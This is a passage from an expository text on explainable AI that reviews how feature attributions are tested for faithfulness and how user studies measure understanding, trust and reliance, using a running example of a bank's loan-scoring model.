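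The deletion test also favours some methods because they work in much the same way. LIME, which runs the model on altered inputs, did particularly well on these measures in *ERASER*. Haufe and colleagues note that Shapley values also depend on removing features, and that methods and measures built on the same idea share its limitations. The deletion test can rank methods in the opposite order to the randomisation test. When Binder and colleagues replaced parts of images with blurred copies, Guided Backprop did substantially better than the plain gradient, although the plain gradient had done better under randomisation.

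### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also check a cue against a known right answer by building the data themselves. Nauta and Seifert describe a classifier trained on artificial images of coloured shapes, where only a few of the shapes determined the class. The classifier was almost always right, so it must have used those shapes, and a true explanation had to include them. In another experiment, researchers added a yellow square to images and checked whether a model's prototypes revealed it. Testing a model with built-in explanations this way fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking.

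A bank could add an invented branch code to its past records, giving code 7 to nearly everyone who defaulted. It would then fit the model to those records, change the code for a few applicants to check that the score changes, and see whether the cues include the code. If the score doesn't change, the model isn't using the code, and a cue that omits it is correct.

Haufe and colleagues describe more realistic benchmarks, including brain scans with artificial lesions and a text collection balanced by gender. In a controlled study they report, explanation methods mostly marked eye-catching parts of images, whether those parts were informative, irrelevant or absent during training. They regard such benchmarks as good at exposing failures, but passing one is only partial evidence that a method works, because no artificial dataset covers everything that happens in real ones.

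A shortcut such as a yellow square is also easier to find when the user is looking for it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) studies shortcuts the user doesn't know about, and reports an earlier assessment in which feature attributions were ineffective when people could not see the shortcut in the image. A heatmap marks regions of an image, so it is badly suited to showing that a model relies on a faint tint over a whole X-ray. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), compares explanations from models that have the shortcut with those from models that don't, so the tester doesn't need to know what the shortcut looks like. This helps researchers rank explanation methods, but a bank that suspects its only model of using a shortcut has no clean model to compare it with.

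### Comparing methods with each other

When there is no known answer to check against, a developer may run several methods and hope that they agree, but they often don't. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed met such disagreements in their daily work. The same study compared six methods on four benchmarks and, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, found median rank correlations below 0.5. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compared methods for ranking columns by importance in relational databases, which spread their data over several linked tables. Most methods agreed well when the model predicted a quantity and much less when it predicted a class, though there were exceptions.

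Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the refused applicant, late payments rank first by LIME's weights but last by Shapley values, if the baseline is the average applicant. Both rankings are right about the same formula, because a LIME weight measures how strongly the output responds to a feature, while a Shapley value measures the feature's share of the gap between the applicant's output and the baseline's. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking first that the methods explain the same output, use the same features and treat missing features in the same way. A disagreement reveals little about the methods unless it remains after these checks.

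Two models can also need different cues even if they always give the same answers. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same explanation method to models of different types that make the same predictions, and finds that the attributions differ. Many tests would count this against the method because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they assume that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is doubtful. Suppose the bank's records have two columns for each applicant's debt, one reported by the applicant and one by a credit agency, and the figures always match. Two models could make identical decisions using different columns, and true cues would name the column each model used.

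Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they are true to the model, since the methods can share a mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement to the training objective, so a developer can choose how much the explanations of the trained model should agree. This spares users some confusion, but it doesn't establish that the explanations are true to the model.

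### What attributions cannot reveal

A mathematical result explains some of these failures. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who looks at a feature's attribution and tries to infer how the output would respond if that feature changed by a limited amount. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its numbers add up to the gap between the output and the average output over the baseline.
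- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's number depends only on its own function.
- The model could be any member of a rich family whose behaviour far from the case can bend freely, as neural networks of moderate size can.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.

Shapley values in the SHAP method and integrated gradients meet the first two. Under these conditions, whatever rule the user applies to the attribution,

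specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of detecting a behaviour across all models that have it, and specificity is its lowest chance of correctly finding nothing across all models that have the alternative behaviour. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit, so using the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

Two versions of the loan model show why. Both treat income and late payments as before. In model A, each 1,000 euros of debt lowers the score by 0.10. In model B, each 1,000 euros lowers it by 0.25 up to a debt of 10,000 euros, and each further 1,000 euros raises it by 0.20, perhaps because people with large debts have already satisfied other lenders. The table gives our applicant's score at different debts.

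| Debt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| 12 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| 15 (her actual debt) | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 16.5 | −0.45 | 0.0 |

With a baseline of no income, no debt and no late payments, any complete and linear method gives the same attributions for both models: income 2.0, debt −1.5, late payment −0.8. Under A, she would get the loan by paying off 3,000 euros. Under B, the same repayment would take her further from the loan, and she would get it by borrowing another 1,500. The attributions for debt match because they depend only on the scores at debts of 15 and 0, and the models' scores can differ in between. The general proof uses the same idea. Whatever the model's behaviour near the case, the model can be changed elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value.

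Despite the theorem, −1.5 is still part of a correct division of the score, but she can't tell from it what to do next. A positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect.

This is a worst case, and real training might avoid such awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used each method to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the model was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

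If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, a user can run the model repeatedly. For example, a user might want to know whether ten pixels that could contain a watermark affect the output. If the output cannot change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs give the user a more than 90% chance of detecting a change of over 1% in the output, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. But the applicant only wants to know whether a debt of 12 would be enough, which takes a single run to check.

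*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributions to groups can succeed. For example, in the version of the loan model with a joint penalty, it is accurate to attribute −1.0 to "debt over 10 together with a late payment", but any split of that penalty between the two features is inaccurate.

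### Cues that hide the real basis

A model's owner could also exploit this freedom deliberately. A post hoc method uses only some of a model's behaviour, such as its output on a baseline or on artificial variations of a case. An owner who knows which inputs the method uses can make the model behave harmlessly on them, so that the cue looks harmless too, without changing the model's decisions about real people. Haufe and colleagues cite work showing that people can manipulate explanation methods into giving arbitrary explanations, and DeYoung and colleagues cite a similar result for attention weights.

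A model's owner can mislead users without altering the model. Because explanation methods disagree, a bank could run several and send applicants the most flattering result. Haufe and colleagues report that faithfulness measures also disagree, so the bank could defend its choice with whichever measure ranked that method highest. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as a goal of the person explaining rather than a virtue of the explanation, and calls pursuing it in AI an ethical issue.

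An auditor is more likely to catch a misleading explanation if they choose the explanation method and the cases after the bank has fixed its model. They can also skip the explanations and submit real applications twice, changing only the postcode. This would catch a model that uses postcodes directly, but not one that relies on something closely related to them instead.

### What a correct cue would be

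The underlying question in these disputes is what a cue is supposed to be correct about. Haufe and colleagues, in a paper revised in April 2026, argue that researchers design algorithms first and rarely state what conclusions users may draw from them. They propose a formal requirement called the statistical association property, under which any feature a method marks as important must be statistically associated with the variable the model predicts.

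Most popular methods fail this because of suppressor variables, features that carry no information about the answer but help to clean up another feature. Haufe and colleagues use the example of blood pressure and age, which a few invented numbers make clearer. Suppose that normal blood pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and that a disease adds 20 and is equally common at all ages. The best model is

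score = pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

A healthy 80-year-old and an ill 40-year-old both have a blood pressure of 140, and a model scores them 0 and 20. Compared with a healthy 60-year-old, the 80-year-old's attribution is +10 for pressure and −10 for age. A reader would naturally conclude that old age protects against the disease, but the model uses age only to correct the pressure reading. A deletion test would support this mistake, because the model gets worse without the age column. Gradients, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals all give weight to features like age that only correct another feature, and so does the model's readable formula.

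Requiring a cue to leave out age suits a doctor looking for risk factors, but it seems wrong for a patient who asks what the model did. Without age, the cue could not tell an 80-year-old why someone with the same blood pressure got a higher score. An attribution that includes age is faithful, but it still leaves a false impression of why the model uses age unless somebody explains that age corrects the blood pressure reading. Similarly, a hiring model with a weight on sex might be exploiting sex or removing its influence from another feature.

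Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different kinds of correctness. They want researchers to begin with what a user needs to know, turn it into a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. They concede that nobody can formally prove that this problem matches what the user wanted. Zhong (2026) likewise notes in *GFGE* that a framework for tracing every claim in an explanation back to its evidence does not establish that the explanation is faithful or that anyone understood it.

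There is still no general measure of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes validation as an open problem, because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg had expected something like this. A cue is simpler than the computation it describes, so a critic can always find an input on which the cue does not match the computation. They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs.

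To run this check on the model with the joint penalty, the bank could take 1,000 recent refusals, reset the main feature named in each letter to its baseline value, and compare the change in the score with the number in the letter. The two would match for most people, but not for those who owe more than 10 and have also paid late, because an attribution splits the penalty between the two features. The bank would then know which applicants need a different letter.

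## Testing whether users understand

Our applicant read an accurate letter and still concluded that the bank rejects anyone who has ever paid late. Comparing the letter with the model would not reveal her mistake. To find it, someone has to ask her a question whose answer shows what she believes. Asking whether she understood the letter would not work, because she would say yes.

### Real users, volunteers or nobody

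Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. The bank would send some refused applicants a new letter and others the old one, and compare how many in each group found errors in their records or got a loan a year later. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essential part of the real one, such as reading a letter to an invented applicant and predicting the bank's next decision. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The bank would measure a proxy for clarity, such as how few features each letter mentions.

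Each level costs less to run than the one before but provides weaker evidence. Counting features is informative only if somebody has already shown that people understand shorter letters better. Yang, Folke and Shafto complain in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) that researchers often treat interpretability as a synonym for brevity. The effect of brevity depends on the reader's expertise and task, and a short explanation can still lead people to the wrong inference. Even so, few researchers use the more expensive levels. Suh and colleagues reported in 2025 that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI validate their explanations with people.

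A program can also stand in for the user. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), an algorithm receives the information a person would see, including the cue, and learns to answer the question the person would face. On three tasks, these agents did relatively well with cues that helped people and worse with cues that didn't. This could save a bank from recruiting volunteers to test a useless letter. But even if an algorithm can extract the answer from a letter, an applicant may not be able to, since she may misread it or have expectations that the algorithm doesn't. Yang and colleagues add that such an agent is itself a black box, so nobody can tell whether its results will carry over to a new kind of explanation.

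### Predicting the model's next output

Most experiments measure understanding by simulatability, which here means being able to predict the model's output by any method, though Lipton used the word for being able to work through the model's calculations. In forward simulation, a person sees a new case and predicts the output. For example, they predict whether the bank approves someone who earns 50, owes 20 and has never paid late. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case with its output and predicts what would happen if the case changed. For example, they see that the bank refused our applicant and predict whether it would have approved her with an income of 50.

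It is easy to run such a test badly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, took four precautions that earlier studies had not combined:

- They never asked people to predict an output whose explanation was in front of them. LIME's explanations include the predicted output, so a reader could copy it.
- They compared people's predictions after seeing explained examples with their predictions after seeing the same examples unexplained, because people learn from examples alone.
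- They chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong. Otherwise, someone who knows the subject could score well by giving the true answer, without knowing anything about the model.
- They made people answer every question. If people can skip questions, a cue that applies to very few cases looks better than it is.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave over 2,100 answers. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated their predictions.

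The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The columns for the two datasets combine both kinds of question, and the columns for the two kinds of question combine both datasets. Before the explanations, accuracy was between 63% and 71%.

| Cue | Film reviews | Income records | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
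| Anchor, an if-then rule that holds near the case | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype, a similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| A series of edits that reverses the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only those for LIME on the income records and prototypes on altered cases were statistically significant. Even these two results are weak evidence, because 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive on average if no cue had any effect. But the study was too small to rule out useful effects elsewhere. The 95% interval for LIME on the income records runs from about 2 to 20 points, and the study would usually have missed an effect of 5 points.

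Hase and Bansal also asked people how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. These ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped with altered cases. People rated the combination of four cues among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions.

### Understanding as a match between two functions

Yang and colleagues formally define what these tests measure. An AI system maps inputs to outputs, and a person who uses it has a mental model of that mapping. The person understands the system to the extent that the two agree. Yang and colleagues use "fidelity" for the probability that the person correctly predicts the system's output. Fidelity differs from the faithfulness of a cue, because even a perfectly faithful cue can fail to improve a user's predictions.

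Their theory predicts how someone will interpret a heatmap. It assumes that, without an explanation, people expect the system to classify an image as they would. When they see a heatmap, they compare it with the one they would draw themselves to justify each possible class, and favour the class whose drawing it resembles. In symbols, for an image x, a heatmap e and a class c,

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

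Here P(c | x) is the person's belief, before seeing the heatmap, that the system chose class c, and the sum runs over all the classes being considered. The term p(e | c, x) measures how well the heatmap fits that class:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ(1 − s))

where s is the similarity between the heatmap and the person's own drawing for c, and λ sets how quickly the fit falls as the two diverge.

In one example, people at first expected the system to label a picture "toaster", but after seeing the heatmap they correctly concluded that it had chosen "quill". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person gives "toaster" a probability of 0.7 and "quill" 0.3, and the heatmap has a similarity of 0.2 to her drawing for "toaster" and 0.8 to the one for "quill". If λ is 4, the fit is 0.16 for "toaster" and 1.80 for "quill", and her probability for "quill" rises to about 0.83.

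Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 images, asking people which of two labels the system had given each one. Some saw a heatmap and others did not. A separate group drew the regions they thought were important for each label. The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the answers of the people who saw heatmaps. Versions of the theory with a less psychologically plausible measure of similarity did worse.

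The theory suggests that heatmaps are least helpful when the model reasons strangely. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier relies on the letter "R" in the corner. A doctor would not mark that corner to justify either "COVID-19" or "healthy", so the heatmap fits both equally badly and hardly changes her belief about the output. The heatmap may alert her that something is wrong with the classifier, but the theory doesn't measure this. Measuring fidelity also doesn't reveal the mistake of the clerk who mixed up the columns for jobs and current accounts, because his predictions are all correct.

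### Heatmaps in front of 455 people

A study in *See What I Mean?* tested whether people could use heatmaps to judge an image classifier. Its 455 online participants each saw 16 images with the classifier's label and a heatmap, and decided whether the label was correct. They were right 51.4% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was 73%. They also seem to have favoured one answer whatever the image, since they got about 70% of one kind of case right and 33% of the other. Nobody did the task without a heatmap, so the study can't show whether the heatmaps helped, hurt or made no difference.

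The researchers designed the study to test CUE, their three-stage model of how people read explanations. In CUE, the stages depend on the display, the reader's goals, and the reader's knowledge of the subject and of chart conventions. The researchers varied the colours of the heatmaps and compared 78 participants with visual impairments, mostly colour blindness, with the rest. The impaired participants were about as accurate but less confident, and found the task harder. The gap in confidence was wider with a colour scheme designed for colour-blind readers than with an ordinary red and blue one.

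This supports the claim that the display affects the reader's experience. It is unclear whether it also affects the conclusions readers draw, since a difference can't show up in a task where everyone is guessing. A more useful lesson for a bank is that asking people how confident they are would have been misleading.

### Rules, weights and memory

In Hase and Bansal's test on new cases, participants had to make predictions without looking back at the explained examples, so a cue may have failed because people forgot it rather than because they never understood it. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) responds to this problem by alternating between teaching and testing. Outside the laboratory, users also differ in how much they must remember. Our applicant has her letter in front of her when she decides what to do, whereas a loan officer may have to recall how the model works while talking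 to a customer.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility. They gave 340 people a decision tree, a set of linear weights, or a mixture of the two as an approximate explanation. Each person then predicted 40 outputs, sometimes with the explanation visible and sometimes without it.

Hiding the decision tree from people who had learnt it reduced their accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. People seem to have found the tree's rules easy to read but hard to remember. Neither form was better overall. With the explanation visible, people were more accurate with rules than with weights on mushrooms (78.7% versus 65.6%), perhaps because the mushroom features combine less linearly. With it hidden, they were more accurate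 with weights than with rules on wine (72.3% versus 63.9%).

Participants also had to alter one feature of a case just enough to change the network's output. On the wine data, they succeeded 26.8% of the time with rules and 43.6% with weights. The rules gave exact thresholds, but these came from a tree that only approximated the network, so a person who moved a value just past the tree's threshold could easily fall short of the network's. A refused applicant would have the same problem if her letter gave 12 as the maximum debt and the bank's model required 11.

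A companion study, *CoAX* by Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), examined how people reason from feature attributions. Its 335 participants received no explanation, unsigned scores for each feature's importance, or signed scores that also showed which output each feature supported. Participants who had trained with either kind of score made better predictions than those who had never seen one, even after the researchers hid the scores.

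The researchers then simulated several ways of reasoning and inferred each person's strategy from the one that best fitted their answers. With signed scores, people added up the evidence on each side. With unsigned scores, only 37–39% reasoned in a similar way, and 22–35% ignored the scores. A few treated the scores as the features' values, as if reading "debt counted for 1.5" as "I owe 1.5". These results suggest that an applicant's letter should say whether each item helped or hurt her.

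The accuracy of people working from memory is better evidence of understanding than the results with the signed scores visible. With the scores visible, someone can add up the bars for a case and work out the output without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by testing people on unexplained cases.

### Seeing the model and missing its mistakes

If understanding a model helps people use it, they should follow it when it is right and correct it when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everybody saw the same apartments and predictions,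 so any differences in behaviour between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, divided into four groups with a model and one without. After ten practice apartments, each person saw twelve new ones. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict and then saw its prediction. All participants gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

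People who could see the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions, as one would expect. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, even though it was more accurate than they were. People who could see the weights were also less likely to correct the model's mistakes on the two unusual apartments. The results were much the same in a second experiment with prices scaled down to match typical American ones.

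The likely reason is that the weights gave people too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out that an apartment's layout was unusual. In the third, people made an estimate before seeing the model's prediction, and those who could see the weights corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. This fits Weick's account of sensemaking, in which people stop looking once they have a good enough explanation. However, the comparison with the earlier experiments is not between randomly assigned groups.

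Experts can miss faults too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools on a model that predicted income. Six used a GAM, and five used SHAP with a boosted-tree model. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, which put a spike at 38 in the model's graph for age. Four of the 11 noticed this problem. One of the others saw the spike, wasn't sure of the reason, and concluded that it "makes sense". On average the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

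Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw the real explanations, and others saw manipulated ones in which the least important features appeared as the most important. The manipulation lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but it did not change how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction represented. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

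The GAM users read their charts more accurately than the SHAP users, which favours readable models. But the two groups were shown explanations of different models, so the difference may not come only from the kind of explanation.

### Understanding, satisfaction, trust, reliance and good decisions

Researchers often report one of these as evidence of another, but they are answers to different questions for a loan officer who works with the bank's model.

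| What a test measures | Question about the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Can he predict the model's decisions and give the right reasons? |
| Satisfaction | Does he find the explanations clear and helpful? |
| Trust | Does he believe that the model is good at its job? |
| Reliance | Does he follow its recommendations? |
| Decision quality | Do the people he approves repay their loans, and do good applicants get approved? |

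Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong, so more reliance is not a goal in itself.

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, describe a case in which people learnt from explanations and made worse decisions. They gave 607 lay people ten units of money and asked them whether to lend it to each of a series of real borrowers, described by ten traits. Lending returned 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. Participants first decided on ten borrowers alone, then on 20 with an AI system's predictions, which half of them saw with LIME explanations, and finally on the original ten again without help. The table gives the share of decisions that earned the most money.

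| Group | Before | With the AI system | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations showed that the system rated competitive borrowers as less likely to repay. Participants already believed this, and the explanations led them to give competitiveness much more weight. When the system recommended lending to one of the most competitive borrowers, people with explanations refused 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people without them. The prediction already accounted for competitiveness, so participants with explanations seem to have counted it twice. A loan officer could make the same mistake by reading "late payment: −0.8" next to an approval and refusing the applicant for the late payment.

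The explanations also contradicted the participants' belief that agreeable borrowers were much more likely to repay. People gave agreeableness less weight while they could see the explanations, then went back to their old view. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports what one already thinks. They found the same pattern among 153 property professionals who estimated rates per square metre for German apartments. Explanations that matched a professional's earlier belief changed it about 50% more than explanations that contradicted it. The difference disappeared for beliefs held with little confidence.

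If explanations mostly strengthen what people already believe, a test has to record those beliefs beforehand. Otherwise, a loan officer who was already right about late payments would seem to have learned this from the explanation.

People can come to trust a system more as they feel they understand it better. In a 2026 experiment described in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. They answered alone, then saw advice from an AI system that the researchers had rigged to be wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw SHAP explanations. On average, participants followed the advice from a right answer to a wrong one about once in the twelve tasks, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

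People who were given explanations found the system more transparent. With the other factors held constant, those who found it more transparent were less likely to adopt its wrong advice (estimated direct effect −0.255). But they also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both perceptions were associated with adopting more wrong advice (estimated indirect effect +0.428). Overall, greater perceived transparency was associated with more errors (+0.173).

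This is evidence about the feeling of understanding, since the researchers measured transparency with statements such as "It was easy for me to understand the inner workings of this AI". They randomly assigned only the explanations, so the links between transparency, trust and errors are correlations. The whole chain from receiving an explanation to adopting wrong advice is also weak, at about 0.03 (0.192 for the effect of explanations on perceived transparency, multiplied by 0.173 for the rest of the chain).

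The type of cue may matter as much as whether users get one. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 26 people think aloud while making predictions from tables and texts with an AI system's help. Feature attributions did not improve their decisions and increased over-reliance. Showing them two similar cases from the training data, with the system's predictions and the true answers, reduced over-reliance, and people did better with these examples than either they or the system did alone. One reason is that users who see that the system was wrong about a similar case can tell that it may be wrong again. A loan officer, for example, could see whether two similar past borrowers repaid and what the system had predicted.

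The sample was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study found examples less useful than attributions in helping people rely on a system appropriately. They also cite an experiment in which making people stop and think improved their reliance on the system but made them like it less. A bank that chose its software by asking officers which version they preferred might therefore choose the one that leads to more mistakes.

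### A test for the loan model

Suppose the bank wants to replace its refusal letter with one that lists how much each feature contributed to the score. It should first state what the new letter is meant to achieve, for example that refused applicants can tell which details counted against them and what would change the result. It then needs a comparison group that reads the current letter about the same applicant. A third group could read the new letter with the contributions swapped between features, as in the survey by Kaur and colleagues. If that group is as satisfied as the one given the correct contributions, satisfaction is a poor measure of understanding.

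Most of the questions should be about applicants whose letters the participants have not seen. The bank should choose these applicants so that half are approved, because otherwise people could score well by always giving the same answer. It should also choose cases where someone who understands the decisions would answer differently from someone making a likely mistake.

| Question | Right answer | Mistake it would reveal |
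|---|---|---|
| A person earns 60, owes 10 and has paid late once. Does the bank approve? | Yes, the score is 1.2 | Thinking that one late payment always means refusal |
| A person earns 20, owes 15 and has never paid late. Does the bank approve? | No, the score is −0.5 | Thinking that a clean record is enough |
| The applicant sells her van. Her debt falls to 12 and her income to 34. Does she get the loan? | No, the score is still −0.3 | Reading "with a debt of 12" as a promise |
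| Would she have got the loan if she lived elsewhere? | No, the model doesn't use her address | Supplying a reason of her own |

People should also explain some of their answers, so that the bank can identify anyone who, like the clerk, predicts correctly but gives a wrong explanation. The bank should ask people how confident they are, but report their confidence separately.

If loan officers will use the explanations too, their test should include cases in which the model is wrong. Suppose a typist has entered our applicant's income as 400 instead of 40. Her score becomes 17.7 and the model recommends approval. The test should measure whether officers who see "income: +20" are more likely to question the entry than officers who see only the recommendation. The experiments on apartment prices suggest they might be less likely, so the bank shouldn't assume the extra information helps. It should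 mix cases with these errors among ordinary ones and not draw attention to them.

The choice of participants can make a letter seem clearer than it is. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed their comprehension questions in one study, nearly as many as they kept, and 165 in the other. This is reasonable for studying how people reason once they have grasped the basics. But the bank can't exclude applicants who find its letters confusing, so its test should include them.

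Finally, the bank has to decide the smallest improvement worth detecting, which determines how many people it needs. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of σ and the smallest improvement of interest is δ, the number of people in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. With a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the bank needs about 48 people per group to detect an improvement of 10 points, and about 189 to detect one of 5 points. The officers' test needs more people if each officer sees only one mistyped application, because each then contributes a single yes or no. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who question the entry would take about 121 officers per group. If the bank doesn't have that many, it should show each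 officer several mistyped applications, though they may become suspicious after the first.

If the letter passes the test with volunteers, the bank can try it on real applicants by sending it to a random half of the people it refuses. It could then compare how many in each half report an error in their records and how many reapply successfully. The letter may make little difference to these applicants even if volunteers answered every question about it correctly, because the volunteers didn't have to find 3,000 euros to pay off a debt.

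## How the definition relates to the goals of explainable AI

Understanding a model is only part of what explainable AI set out to achieve. Much of the field took shape around a programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which was planned in 2015 and carried out its research over the four years from 2017 (Gunning, Vorm et al., 2021). DARPA's 2016 call for proposals asked for methods that would let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The cue-based definition covers understanding but doesn't mention trust or management.

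### What DARPA's programme wanted

Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that an explainable system can explain its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. The loan letter does only the first. Our applicant can learn from it what lowered her score, but not how often the model refuses people who would have repaid, or what it will do with her next application.

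The programme's intended user was someone who depends on a system's recommendations or actions, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of the system's alerts to investigate, or an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. In the bank, this user would be the loan officer. The applicant has no obvious place in the scheme because she doesn't use the model and can't choose to ignore it, but the definition in terms of cues counts her as a user.

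Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha insisted that the developers test the explanations on people, although an automatic measure would have been more convenient. Their framework had five kinds of measure:

- how clear and useful people found an explanation;
- the user's mental model, for example whether they could predict what the system would do or say where it was weak;
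- performance on the task;
- whether people trusted the system when they should;
- whether they could find and correct its errors, which the framework listed as "extra credit".

The experiments compared four conditions: the new system with full, partial and no explanations, and a leading system that could not provide explanations. The last condition is easy to forget. Suppose loan officers make the right decision 80% of the time with an opaque model, 74% with a readable model whose explanations are switched off, and 78% with them switched on. The explanations raise accuracy by four percentage points, but the bank would still do better with the opaque model. A study that compared only the readable model with and without explanations would not show this.

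### Which aims cues can serve

Gunning and Aha illustrate the programme's concept with six questions a user might ask a system. For the loan model, cues answer some of these questions much better than others.

| Question | What cues about the loan model offer | What else the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | Income +2.0, debt −1.5, late payment −0.8 | Reasons for the weights, if she thinks them unfair |
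| Why not something else? | A comparison with an applicant whom the bank approved | The same |
| When do you succeed? | Very little | Repayment records for people with different scores |
| When do you fail? | Hints, such as a weight that makes no sense | Records of mistakes, and ideally a trial |
| When can I trust you? | Whether the model used sensible features in this case | Error rates on similar cases |
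| How do I correct an error? | The values that the bank entered | Somebody with the authority to change them and decide again |

The answers to the two questions about success and failure depend on the world as well as the model. The formula shows that a person who scores 0.5 gets a loan, but not whether such people repay. The loan officer has a good reason to follow the model if 95 in 100 repay, but not if only 60 do, and the cue looks the same in both cases. Failures are also hard to count. The bank finds out when an approved borrower defaults, but it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them as an experiment.

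Users need this outside evidence to judge whether to trust a model, because a cue can raise trust in a bad model as easily as in a good one, as the earlier experiments with car prices suggested. Cues can still help when the evidence of accuracy is misleading, as it was for the pneumonia models.

Users need power as well as information to manage a system. Our applicant may see that the late payment on her record is a clerical error, but she can't fix it if the bank has no procedure for corrections. DARPA's framework could treat correction as a bonus because its users already had some control over their systems, but for her, correction may be the explanation's only purpose.

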